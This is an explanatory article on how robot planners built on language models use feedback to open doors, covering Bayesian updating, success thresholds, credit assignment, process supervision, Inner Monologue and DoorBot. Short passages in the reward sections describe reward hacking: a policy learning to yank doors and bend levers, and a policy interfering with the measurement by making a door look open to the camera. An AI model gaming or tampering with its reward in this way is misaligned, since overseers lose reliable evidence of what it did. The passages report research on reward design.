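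Wang, Zhao and Zhang defend the critical agent by arguing that checking is easier than producing, as it often is with mathematical proofs. Unlike a proof, however, an instruction such as "open the cellar door" doesn't contain everything needed to check it. They acknowledge that their text descriptions leave out visual and spatial cues of real homes, and that the models can miss hazards outside their knowledge. A discussion with GPT-4o takes 10 to 15 seconds and costs about five cents, which they consider acceptable before a household task but too slow for fast control.

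### Comparing advice with the best move

Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" depend on judgement, but in some simulated worlds a computer can work out the best action exactly. In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) gave language models situations from six simulated environments and compared each model's advice with an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the highest possible reward in that environment.

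A model giving advice might have to say whether a proposed action was the best one, choose the better of two, or name the best action itself. In the simplest environment it might also have to name the best next situation, and for a robot arm it might have to say how to correct a given movement. The better of two actions was the one with the higher Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts optimally from then on. This scoring can penalize an action that works but takes a detour.

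DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was the strongest text model in the study. Its accuracy on the three main kinds of advice was as follows.

| Environment | Task | Better of two actions | Best action | Is this action best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | cross a small grid without falling off a cliff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Door Key | fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 98% | 99% | 100% |
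| Four Rooms | find a way through four rooms | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| ALFWorld | do household chores described in text | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| HierarchyCraft | gather materials and make tools to get a diamond | 89% | 78% | 91% |
| Robomimic | lift an object with a robot arm | 56% | 0% | 46% |

R1 was almost perfect at the locked door in Door Key. However, the description lists the key, the walls and the door, and states that the door is locked, so the model only has to work out the order of the steps. Even so, smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B named the best action only 44% of the time, and small models tended to prefer whichever of two actions came first in the question.

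Accuracy also depended on whether the models knew the environment's dynamics, the rules for what each action leads to. When Li and Zhong left these rules out of the description, R1's accuracy at naming the best action fell from 100% to 58% in Cliff Walking and from 99% to 87% in Door Key. The drop may be smaller in Door Key because keys and doors work there much as they do elsewhere, so a model can fill in the rules from general knowledge.

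In HierarchyCraft, which has 201 possible actions and long chains of dependencies, models often reasoned correctly from wrong assumptions about how the environment worked, and so reached wrong answers. Stronger models sometimes added a concern that wasn't part of the task. For example, R1 occasionally rejected the shortest route in Cliff Walking in order to stay well away from the edge. This was an error because the optimal policy is defined only by the number of steps, though many people would want a real robot to keep the same distance.

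R1 did much worse with the robot arm. It was no better than chance at choosing between two movements, and it never named the best movement. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so Li and Zhong had to reduce the choices to a list and set a threshold for what counted as a match. The score of zero therefore doesn't mean that every movement R1 suggested would have failed to lift the object. But when they asked R1 to correct a given movement, and counted any answer within the threshold as correct, it was right only 7% of the time.

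The text gave the positions of the gripper and the object, but Li and Zhong found that models often used the right formula for the gripper's final position and then miscalculated the result. Images helped somewhat. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a vision-language model, picked the better of two movements 82% of the time from a single picture, although no vision-language model could name the best movement either. Adding a record of earlier steps raised the 32B version's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 18% to 62%.

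A small experiment with a simulated robot found a similar division between the problems models could fix by discussing a plan and those they couldn't. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of a Socratic Chain-of-Thoughts (SocraCoT) Reasoning Method*, Bot and Xu (2025) asked GPT-4o to write code that would drive a robot to an object and stop one metre away. In one version, one model listed the steps, another looked for ways the list could fail and revised it, and others wrote and reviewed the code. In 20 runs, Bot and Xu compared this with step-by-step planning without criticism and with no step-by-step planning. Both kinds of planning made code errors less frequent, and most of the remaining failures happened because the robot lost track of the object or misjudged the distance. It was unclear whether the criticism itself helped, and Bot and Xu call the study preliminary.

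R1 and GPT-4o are old models. The closest test of current ones is *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), which gave simulated robot tasks to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. None completed any of the 25 main tasks. On 25 easier tasks, at least one model succeeded 44% of the time, and success fell as the robots had more joints to control. These results don't show how well the same models would judge a written plan, since choosing between two actions is often easier than producing one. A limited search found no 2026 study that tested current models on text-only checking, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes in calculating where a gripper ends up, but they will have no more information about a bolt that nobody mentioned.

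### When the deciding fact is missing

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes models' mistakes about the physical world largely to text itself, because understanding language does not guarantee physical insight. This explanation combines two problems that need different remedies. A model may reason badly about facts it has, as R1 did with the robot arm. More training, more careful reasoning or a critic might fix that, and the survey recommends several such measures. None of them will help if the model lacks the fact that decides the question.

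Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a door is locked, and the judge again has only the description "grey door, lever handle on the right". The effect of the description on the odds follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of "locked" after reading = odds before × (chance of this description if locked ÷ chance of this description if unlocked)

If whoever wrote the description never tried the handle, they would have written the same words whether or not the door was locked. The fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change. A debater can still improve the starting odds with general knowledge, for example by pointing out that caretakers usually lock cellar doors. Once both debaters have said what they know about doors like this one, further rounds can make the judge more confident without adding any information.

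Pulling the handle does change the odds. Suppose the judge puts the chance that the door is locked at 10%, and the robot misreads the result of a pull once in 20 times. If the robot reports that the door didn't move, the chance that it is locked rises to about 68%.

Friction can be just as hard to determine in words alone. Suppose a door resists opening with a force of 12 newtons at the handle. One model attributes all of this to stiff hinges, while another attributes 5 newtons to the hinges and 7 to a closing mechanism that the camera can't see. Both explanations fit the force the robot measured while opening the door. If only the hinges resist, the door will stay where it is when the robot lets go, but a closing mechanism would exceed the friction by 2 newtons and swing the door shut, perhaps on the robot. The robot can find out which explanation is right by easing its grip slightly and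 sensing whether the door starts to move back.

This example follows a result in *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026). The paper shows that a steady load and friction are indistinguishable as long as a part moves in only one direction. Its simulated robot starts from a vision-language model's guesses about what can move, what resists and what may be locked, then corrects them by touch. No guess can reduce the probability of an alternative to zero, so touch can always overturn the model's guesses. In new kitchens, the robot completed 80% of tasks when it started from the model's guesses and 98% when it knew every part in advance.

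Touch has limits too. Mabrok proves that it can't distinguish a jammed door from one held by a lock that the vision-language model failed to list, such as a bolt near the top, so the robot has to look again. In scenes that included such cases, a second look raised the number of completed tasks from 284 to 329 out of 366.

Somebody could add each new observation to the text for the models to discuss, but the difficulty then lies in writing the description. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), which used language models to pick out useful actions for training, assumed a component that turned observations into accurate words. It lists this assumption as a limitation because complicated scenes are hard to put into words. Somebody describing a door can easily leave out the hinges if they don't know what the models will disagree about.

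### What reading can catch

Still, a robot that tries out every bad plan will break things needlessly, and a reader can catch many bad plans from the text alone. The reader can spot steps in the wrong order, such as pulling before releasing the latch, or a plan that uses a key the robot never picked up, which requires no other knowledge of the door. If the owner has said that the cat must stay in, the reader can also reject a plan that leaves the door open, however well the robot would carry it out. And as the microwave examples show, models have learned about many common hazards from text.

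Gao and colleagues sort faulty plans by the remedy they need. A plan that breaks a rule needs repair, and one the robot physically cannot carry out needs replanning around what it can do. If a plan relies on missing information, the robot needs another observation or an answer from the user. A text-only check can therefore be useful even when its result is inconclusive. In the argument about the locked door, the most helpful response from one of the models would be that nobody knows yet and the robot should try the handle.

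Checking whether a robot can carry out a plan usually requires measurements as well as words. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) criticizes earlier planners that used a language model's plan without checking either its logic or its geometry. The steps "grasp the lever, press it down, pull" are in a sensible order, but a grasp that lets the robot press the lever may leave its elbow against the wall when it has to pull. Checking each skill separately can miss this, because the problem appears only at a later step. Before the robot moves, the paper's planner therefore searches for a whole sequence of movements that is geometrically possible.

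Even a check that includes geometry covers only the scene at the time of the check. Gao and colleagues conclude that such a check can't replace protection at the level of individual motor commands, since conditions may change after the plan has passed. If somebody walks up to the other side of the door while the robot is reaching for the handle, the robot should stop, even though every sentence in the plan may still be correct.

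## What a door that opens, or stays shut, can correct

Pulling the handle gives the robot evidence that no description contains, but there is more than one possible explanation if the door stays shut. The door may be locked, it may open the other way, or the gripper may have slipped. How much the result should change anyone's opinion depends on how likely that result would be under each explanation.

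### Three explanations and one pull

Suppose a language model has advised the robot to press the lever and pull. Before the robot moves, its software assigns a probability of 0.60 that the door is unlocked and opens towards the robot (a pull door), 0.25 that it is unlocked and opens away from the robot (a push door), and 0.15 that it is locked. Pulling opens a pull door only 80% of the time, because the gripper sometimes slips off the lever, and never opens a push door or a locked door.

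Bayes' rule applies to the result of a pull just as it does to a written description. To update the odds between two explanations, we multiply them by the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the robot pulls and the door stays shut. This happens on 20% of pulls on a pull door and every pull on a push door, so the ratio is 0.2, and the odds of a pull door against a push door fall from 2.4 to 0.48. A locked door also stays shut on every pull, so the ratio between a push door and a locked one is 1, and the odds remain 5 to 3 in favor of a push door.

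Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a failed pull gives 0.12, 0.25 and 0.15. These add up to 0.52, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29. The model's advice is now probably wrong, and the robot should try a push.

Pushing needs no grip, so suppose it opens a push door 95% of the time. If the door opens, it was a push door. If it stays shut, the odds of a push door against a locked one drop from 5:3 to 1:12. The table shows a robot whose attempts all fail.

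| | Pull door | Push door | Locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| After a failed pull | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| After a failed push as well | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| After a second failed pull | 13% | 7% | 80% |

The failed push nearly rules out what had been the most likely explanation, so a pull door becomes more likely again, although nobody has pulled in the meantime. Trying alternatives like this helps with real doors. Wang and colleagues report that their robot succeeded in every attempt on five doors when it could do so, compared with 40% when it had to guess at the start.

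The last row is correct only if one slip doesn't make another more likely, which may not be true. If the lever is greasy, the gripper will probably slip again, and 80% is too high. The calculation also covers only the explanations it was given. If a wedge on the far side is holding the door, the robot will become more and more certain of a lock that isn't there. The robot also has to be able to tell whether the door opened, and a camera-based verifier sometimes gets this wrong.

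### At most one bit

Information theory measures how much the robot can expect to learn from the pull. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a result with probability *p*, the uncertainty beforehand is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The door opens with probability 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, so the uncertainty about the result is H(0.48), or almost exactly 1 bit. Of that, 0.60 × H(0.80), or about 0.43 bits, is uncertainty about the gripper, because even somebody who knew it was a pull door couldn't predict whether the gripper would slip. The remaining 0.57 bits are what we learn about the door from the pull.

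This figure is an average over both results. At the start, the uncertainty about the three kinds of door is 1.35 bits. If the door opens, the uncertainty falls to zero. If the door stays shut, the robot learns that its best guess was poor, but its uncertainty rises to 1.51 bits because no explanation is now clearly more likely than the others.

A yes-or-no result gives at most one bit on average, because H(*p*) peaks at 1, when both results are equally likely. Even a robot that never slips needs at least three results to find the right one of eight equally likely explanations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on training language models, applies the same limit to tasks that a model either passes or fails, and adds that the result carries less information when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.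 A robot that opens 99 doors in 100 gets at most 0.08 bits on average from the next one.

A graded score could provide more information than whether the door opened, although according to the essay, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits from it. A robot can also make several observations while pulling the door instead of a single one at the end.

### How far is open?

In *Zero-Shot Robot Manipulation from Passive Human Videos*, Bharadhwaj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a model on kitchen videos to predict how a person's hand would move in a given scene, then had a robot arm copy the predicted movement. One of their test objects was a small hinged door on a table. Without a set goal, the robot opened the door when it was closed or closed it when it was open in 45% of 20 trials. In a separate analysis of 15 trials with a closed door, the door ended at least partly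 open in over 70%. When the robot received a picture of an open door as its goal, it succeeded in 30% of 20 trials.

The door result is therefore 30%, 45% or over 70%, depending on the definition. The threshold alone doesn't explain the spread, because the trials also differed in how the door started and whether the robot had a goal. In an invented series that isolates the threshold's effect, ten pulls leave a door at 0, 0, 2, 5, 12, 30, 48, 55, 70 and 90 degrees. The success rate is 80% if any movement counts, 40% with a threshold of 45 degrees and 20% with a threshold of 60.

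Researchers choose different thresholds. *UniDoorManip* (2024) uses 45 degrees for pull doors, as Wang and colleagues do. *CoorDex* (2026) requires a humanoid robot to open a fridge door to at least 60 degrees and hold it open for a set time. In *Spatial-Language Attention Policies for Efficient Robot Learning* (2023), a drawer counts as open at 50% for one robot and at 100% for another, because the first robot's fixed base sometimes stood too close for the drawer to open fully. Timing also matters. One criterion in *ForceBench* (2026), a set of tests for tasks that depend on force, applies to the final state, so a part that reached the right angle earlier and then moved away does not pass.

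A strict threshold can also discard evidence. If the gripper slips when the door has moved five degrees, a 45-degree test records a failure, even though the movement shows that the door is unlocked and opens towards the robot. Suppose half of all slips happen after the door has started to move. If any movement counts, 90% of pulls on a pull door count as successes, and the pull yields 0.71 bits instead of 0.57. But many locked doors rattle a little in their frames, so the threshold can't be zero. A threshold of a few degrees is sensible for testing which way the door opens, but it doesn't show whether the robot can get through.

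### Errors that survive an open door

Suppose a robot presses a door's lever and pulls, and the door opens. The model's explanation is that the lever released the latch, but the lever is broken and the door was already ajar. Both explanations give pressing and pulling an 80% chance of opening the door, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and even a thousand successes with the door ajar would not change the odds. The robot can reveal the error by trying an action for which the explanations give different probabilities, such as pulling the edge of the door without touching the lever. Otherwise, the error will not show up until someone shuts the door fully and pressing the lever fails to open it.

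In a test reported in *Opening Articulated Structures in the Real World* (2024), researchers deliberately gave a robot wrong estimates of the radius of one cupboard's door, the distance between hinge and handle. The robot used the estimate to plan the arc along which it moved its gripper. With a firm grip, it opened the door a fair way even when the estimate was 10 centimetres too large or too small. A verifier that reported only "opened" would therefore have given no reason to change the estimate. But the door opened less far when the estimate was too small, so a record of angles would have contained some evidence of the error.

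Harm can go unrecorded in the same way. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test in July 2024 in which a humanoid robot called Nadia tried to go through three laboratory doors in a row. It opened the third door after 1 minute 21 seconds and fell 9 seconds later. A record of door openings alone would show three successes out of three. The fall was obvious, but a strained hinge is easy to miss because the door still opens just as well for a while. Someone has to measure such damage separately. One *ForceBench* task does this by requiring the latch to be intact at the end.

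The goal itself may also be wrong. A cold-store door that should have stayed shut opens as readily as one somebody wanted open, so its opening is no evidence of what anyone wanted. A complaint from the store manager would be evidence, but that is a separate observation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they gave their robot goals. In about 40% of the failures, the robot did something reasonable that wasn't the goal, such as opening the bottom drawer when the picture showed the top one open. They could count these as failures because they had the picture to compare with, whereas a test that only checked whether a drawer was open would have passed them.

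### Ten steps and one failure

A robot's plan for opening a door may have ten steps, from driving up to it to letting go of the handle. If the door is still shut at the end, the robot faces a credit assignment problem, which *GraphHCA* (2026) describes as determining how to attribute a final outcome to the decisions that produced it.

Suppose each of a plan's ten steps goes wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and a single error keeps the door shut. The plan then works about 60% of the time. After a failure, the probability that a step went wrong rises from 5% to about 12.5% for every step. The robot now has good reason to think that something went wrong, but no evidence about which step. If exactly one step was wrong, finding it takes 3.3 bits of information, or up to four well-chosen yes-or-no checks along the way, such as whether the gripper was on the lever after step five.

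Success is ambiguous too, since the robot may have bumped into the frame at step three and recovered at step four. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) calls the final outcome a coarse and delayed signal for steps that contribute very unequally. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes credit assignment as the main bottleneck in training language models both to reason and to act, and says it gets worse as tasks grow more complex.

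Repetition helps if the attempts differ. If the robot holds the lever near its tip in half of 200 attempts and near its pivot in the other half, comparing the two success rates shows whether the grip matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general result of this kind. Their method takes records of whole attempts, each with only a total reward, and fits a reward to every step so that the steps add up to the totals. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

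*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* ÷ *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps and *n* the number of recorded attempts. *C* measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded attempts did. Under this formula, a plan with twice as many steps needs eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee, which is a lot but not hopeless. If the records contain no pushes, however, *C* has no upper limit for a policy that pushes, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

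The difference can be far larger when the robot has to discover the right actions. A keypad lock with a four-digit code takes up to 10,000 attempts to open if the only feedback is whether the door opens. If a light came on after each correct digit, 40 key presses would be enough. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a gap can arise in a task with only two steps. When the learner sees only the total reward, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that determine the reward, but it grows roughly with the square of that number when the learner sees a reward after each step. This is a constructed worst case, and the paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from results alone under conditions that rule out such cases.

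### From evidence to reward

So far the robot has used each result once, to decide what to try next. In reinforcement learning, the result serves as a reward, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. Nobody has to decide whether the door was locked or the gripper slipped. Occasional slips average out over thousands of attempts, but a mistake in what the reward measures persists because every attempt repeats it.

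Suppose a gentle pull opens the door 80% of the time, while a hard yank opens it 95% of the time and bends the lever slightly. A record showing only that the door opened once is very weak evidence of a yank, because a yank is only about 1.2 times as likely as a gentle pull to open it (0.95 ÷ 0.80). But over 1,000 attempts each, yanking earns about 950 rewards and pulling gently earns about 800. A policy trained on this reward will learn to yank every door.

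Such training works even though it gives the model very little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay estimates that a language model gets about 3 bits of information per token when it learns to predict text, but less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens when its only feedback is whether a long chain of reasoning succeeded. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, accepts this count but argues that the few bits are enough because all of them concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. In line with this view, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that reinforcement learning worked as well when it adjusted a small set of added parameters as when it adjusted the whole model.

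The blog post adds that the model must already succeed some of the time. A robot that never opens the door gets a reward of zero after every attempt and learns nothing. In a footnote, the post also sets aside the possibility that the reward measures the wrong thing. That is the problem with the bent lever, and if the post is right that the robot can learn efficiently from these few bits, it will quickly learn to yank.

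### Judging the steps instead

A trainer who doesn't want the door yanked could judge the pull as well as its result. This is process-based feedback, or process supervision. Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision on school maths problems, but note that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions. They counted wrong final answers, and also solutions that had the right answer but contained a wrong step.

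| Training | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions step by step | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers, plus a verifier trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, plus a verifier trained on single steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The final answers are about equally good with either kind of training, but the reasoning isn't. The last column is noisy because the people who marked the steps often disagreed. In one solution, a model trained on final answers had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right number. A verifier that checks only the answer can't catch this mistake, just as a door sensor can't detect a broken lever if the door was already ajar.

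Verifiers trained only on final answers still became fairly good at spotting wrong steps. Their verdicts matched human labels for single steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar effect, in which rewarding a model only for correct verdicts on outcomes also improved its judgement of steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this effect may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. With doors, a wrong step is more likely to lead to a correct prediction, as it did for the cupboard with the wrong radius.

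With more labels and harder problems, step-by-step judgement also improved the final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps and used them to train a verifier to pick the best of many solutions. On recent science and maths exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers. The two had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to easier credit assignment, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one.

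For a robot, it is harder to say what a correct step is. A teacher can check a line of algebra, but hardly anyone can say in advance whether the gripper should hold the lever two centimetres from the end or four. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's single action is often unclear and that researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. One such estimate is the advantage:

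advantage of a step = chance of success after the step − average chance of success before it

If the robot opens the door in 50 of 100 attempts that start in front of it, and in 80 of 100 that start with a particular grip, that grip has an advantage of 0.30. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages can serve as rewards for single steps. These rewards help with credit assignment, but they are calculated from the same results and leave out whatever those results leave out, so the yank would score higher than the gentle pull.

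A person who watches the arm can give the yank a low score even though the door opened. Uesato and colleagues give another reason to judge actions directly. A policy rewarded for results can gain by interfering with the measurement, for instance by making a door look open to the camera. If a person scores each action on its own merits, a later change in the measurement doesn't increase the reward for that action.

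But the people who judge the steps have to understand them, and replacing them with a model brings back the problem of an unreliable judge. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models that score steps can be biased and open to exploitation, whereas rewards for outcomes are hard to exploit if the verifier is trustworthy. Uesato and colleagues suggest judging results where a reliable and complete measure exists, and steps otherwise. A door's angle is a reliable measure but far from complete, so a trainer could reward the angle and separately penalize any step in which the gripper pulls harder than the lever can bear.

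## Feeding results back during the task: Inner Monologue and DoorBot

A robot can use the result of an action without any training, as long as the planner receives it before choosing the next step. SayCan's planner did not receive results, because it treated every skill as completed. A few months later, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), from an overlapping group at Google, addressed this by turning results into text and adding them to the planner's prompt, the text that the language model continues.

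### A planner that reads what happened

The planner is an ordinary language model with no extra training. Its prompt contains a few worked examples, the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. After the robot performs each skill, another program or a person adds a line about the result, and the model continues the text with the next step. Huang and colleagues compare this to people talking to themselves as they try to unlock a door, notice that a key doesn't fit and try another.

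At a door, the loop could start with the model generating "grasp the handle". The robot runs that skill, and a success detector (a program that uses sensor data to decide whether the skill worked) reports a failure. The software adds "grasp the handle: failed" to the prompt, which makes another grasp the most likely continuation. The detector reports that the second grasp succeeded, so the model continues with "press the handle down". If that fails twice, the model may output the question "Is there a key?" If somebody types that it is in the desk drawer, the next step is to open the drawer.

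Huang and colleagues used three kinds of feedback. A success report is a yes or no for one skill. A scene description is given at every step and lists the objects in view or the parts of the task already done. Human answers are free-form replies to questions the planner generates.

In one test, a robot arm stacked blocks and sorted items on a table while the researchers added random errors to its movements. A planner that received a list of objects only at the start completed 20% of the tasks. It completed 40% with success reports, 45% with an updated list of objects, and 90% with both. Success reports made the robot retry failed moves, and the updated list included objects that other objects had hidden at first.

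In the second real-world test, in an office kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks, compared with 48.7% for a planner that received success reports and 60.4% when a person also named the objects in view. The gap was widest when somebody deliberately made a skill fail. SayCan then completed none of the drawer tasks, while the planners with feedback completed 44.4%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The language models are from 2022 or earlier, and a planner that receives no information about failures will inevitably do badly when somebody causes one. People or scripts supplied some of the feedback. In simulation, success reports made little difference to some tasks, such as putting all the blocks into one bowl (52% success without them, 46% with them).

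### Reading the motors at a door

On real robots, *Inner Monologue* judged success from camera images, which can't show how hard a handle resists. Wang and colleagues added measurements from the joints of their robot, DoorBot. In the version where Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, replaces the hand-written table as planner, it receives the earlier actions and any error signal, much as in the loop above.

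DoorBot detects contact without touch sensors by measuring the electric current in its arm motors, which rises when a motor pushes harder, and the resistance its gripper meets while closing. When the arm turns a handle, it follows a series of commanded positions. If the handle stops, the arm keeps pushing towards the next position and the current jumps, most clearly at the elbow. Wang and colleagues used preliminary tests to set a threshold that distinguishes a handle reaching the end of its travel from a collision.

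These measurements change what the robot does next. If the gripper closes with little resistance, it has missed the handle, and the robot approaches the door again. If the current is high while the robot turns the handle, the direction is probably wrong or the door is locked, so the robot tries the other direction. Once the handle has turned, the robot draws it back slightly to find out whether the door opens by pulling or pushing, the question that Pull and Push debated. The current at the elbow rises or falls depending on which it is, and the robot drives its base accordingly. If the gripper loses the handle while the door is opening, the robot starts the sequence again.

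### Twenty doors on a campus

Wang and colleagues tested the robot in 20 places across eight university buildings, none of which had appeared in its training data. The robot started from a random position near the door, with the door in view. A trial ended when the robot finished or did something that could cause damage. It counted as a success if the door had opened beyond 45 degrees or, for drawers, if the drawer had opened fully. Four versions of the system each made five attempts at each place, for a combined total of 400 trials.

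| Who picks the next skill | Who picks the grasp | Crossbar | Lever | Knob | Cabinet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 28% | 28% | 52% | 92% | 50% |
| Hand-written table | Gemini | 32% | 52% | 76% | 92% | 63% |
| Gemini | Trained grasp model | 64% | 88% | 92% | 100% | 86% |
| Hand-written table | Trained grasp model | 76% | 92% | 92% | 100% | 90% |

The cabinets were easy and raise every average. Over crossbars, levers and knobs alone, the best version succeeded in about 87% of attempts.

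One of the paper's questions was whether vision-language models can plan the task or guide the movement. Gemini planned almost as well as the hand-written table, succeeding in 86% of attempts compared with the table's 90%. But it still made strange mistakes. It sometimes sent the robot back to approach the door immediately after a grasp, and it didn't always act on an error signal.

Gemini did much worse at guiding the movement. With the hand-written table as planner, success fell from 90% to 63% when Gemini chose where to grasp. A small error in the image can become a large error in physical space, especially when the camera views a handle from the side. The grasp model had learned from 1,303 labelled photographs of handles to predict where to hold a handle, which way to turn it and how wide an arc to follow.

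Newer models than Gemini 1.5 Pro still have this difficulty. *ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a real arm for six tasks, such as driving a screw and inserting a USB plug. Astra succeeded in 2 of 60 attempts when it could only specify the hand's position, and in 54 of 60 when it could call routines that controlled force on their own and reported their measurements. Astra takes seconds to make each decision, but contact between a plug and a socket changes much faster.

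DoorBot's remaining failures had two main causes, though Wang and colleagues give no count for each. One was that the grasp model's small dataset did not cover C-shaped crossbars, and no version ever opened a door with one. If this door had five attempts like the others, it accounts for half of the best version's ten failures. The other was that the depth camera could not measure doors with large areas of glass well enough for the robot to locate their surface. Feedback probably helps little in either case, because a robot that tries again will make the same wrong estimate.

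Two comparisons show what the motor readings contribute. In one, the five-door test, the robot succeeded only 40% of the time without feedback. That version chose at random which way to turn the handle and whether to push or pull, so removing feedback would have lowered the success rate less for a robot that guessed better.

For the other comparison, Wang and colleagues asked models to judge the same things from images. Gemini was right about push or pull for 65% of doors, the state of the grasp 30% of the time, whether a lever had unlocked 94% of the time, and how the opening had gone 89% of the time. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, was right about push or pull only 15% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The motor readings were right every time. Wang and colleagues do not report how many doors the robot would have opened if it had relied on the images.

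### A slipped grip or a locked door

Taking a reading during the pull can correct more errors than only checking at the end whether the door opened, because a door that stays shut looks the same whether the gripper slipped or the lock held. The earlier robot's gripper slips on one pull in five. Suppose slips are equally common on all three kinds of door, and the robot can now measure whether its gripper kept hold.

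| What the robot knows | Pull door | Push door | Locked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| The door stayed shut | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| The door stayed shut and the gripper slipped | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| The door stayed shut and the gripper held | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

If the robot has only the verdict, it should try a push. If it also knows that the gripper slipped, it has learned nothing about the door and should take a better grip and pull again. If the gripper held, pulling again is pointless. Knowing whether the gripper slipped raises the average information a pull gives about the door from 0.57 to 0.78 bits. The reading is useful even if it is imperfect. If the robot confuses a slip with a firm grip once in 20 times, the probability that the door opens by pulling is 55% after a reported slip and 2% after a reported hold.

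In Mabrok's early runs with a simulated robot body, the robot judged free doors to be jammed because it assumed that the force it commanded reached the door. A slipping hand passes on little of that force. Mabrok instead uses the force measured by a wrist sensor, and a failed attempt counts as evidence of a lock only in proportion to how far that force exceeded what an unlocked door would need.

A slip can also look like success, because when a gripper slides off a handle, the hand moves away from the door frame just as it would if the door were opening. *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2026) presents a method that estimates how a door moves while the robot is handling it. The method assumes a firm grip, so it cannot distinguish a large slip from an opening door.

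Sun and colleagues' software reports a stall if the hand is in contact, its target has moved two millimetres in six control steps, and the hand has covered less than 35% of that distance. It reports a slip if the gripper is closed and the force drops below half its recent peak. The force can also drop when a stiff door suddenly comes free, so the robot should check that it is still holding something.

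They also built a simulated test that resembles the locked-door problem. The robot already holds the handle of a door that is either locked or stiff. A stiff door comes free at between 6 and 11 newtons, and a pull of more than 15 newtons damages the handle. In one recorded trial, the model GPT-6.1 Sol set the pull to 12 newtons. The door didn't move, and the report gave an average force of 8.8 newtons and a flag meaning that the mechanism had stopped. The average alone couldn't show that the door was locked, because some stiff doors need more force than that. But the software sets the flag only if the pull reached at least 95% of the set force. That is 11.4 newtons, enough to free any stiff door, so the flag justified Sol's conclusion that the door was locked.

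Without force readings, Sol moved the handle in small steps until a safety limit stopped the arm. It again concluded correctly that the door was locked, but by then it had applied 25 newtons to the handle. GPT-6 Astra judged all 20 doors in the test correctly with and without force readings. Without them, however, it damaged the handles of all ten locked doors, which checking only its answers would not have revealed.

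### What a report can express

A planner gets only the information that its feedback can express. DoorBot's error signals cover a handle out of reach, a missed or lost handle and a collision or obstruction, but none means "locked". If the handle won't turn in either direction, the planner can receive only the collision or obstruction signal. Trying again is a reasonable response to that signal, although a person would look for the key. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot failed to pick up a purple block that they had deliberately made too heavy. Given the hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

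Sun and colleagues measured the effect of vocabulary by giving models the same experiences in different forms. In three simulated tasks, a model had to decide whether a cube was heavy or light, whether a bar's weight was off-centre, and whether a door was locked or stiff. The table shows how often it decided correctly.

| What the model received | GPT-6.1 Sol | Five smaller models |
|---|---|---|
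| No force information | 73% | 57% |
| Words for events, such as "contact" or "slip" | 70% | 64% |
| A graph of the force | 100% | 71% |
| Raw force readings | 100% | 69% |
| Physical quantities with a margin of error | 100% | 85% |

Event words did not help Sol with these decisions. Holding a cube still is not an event, so the software had nothing to report, and Sol classified four out of five heavy cubes as light. Sol was always right when it was given numbers or a graph. The smaller models needed the software to do the physics, for example by reporting a mass in kilograms instead of a list of forces.

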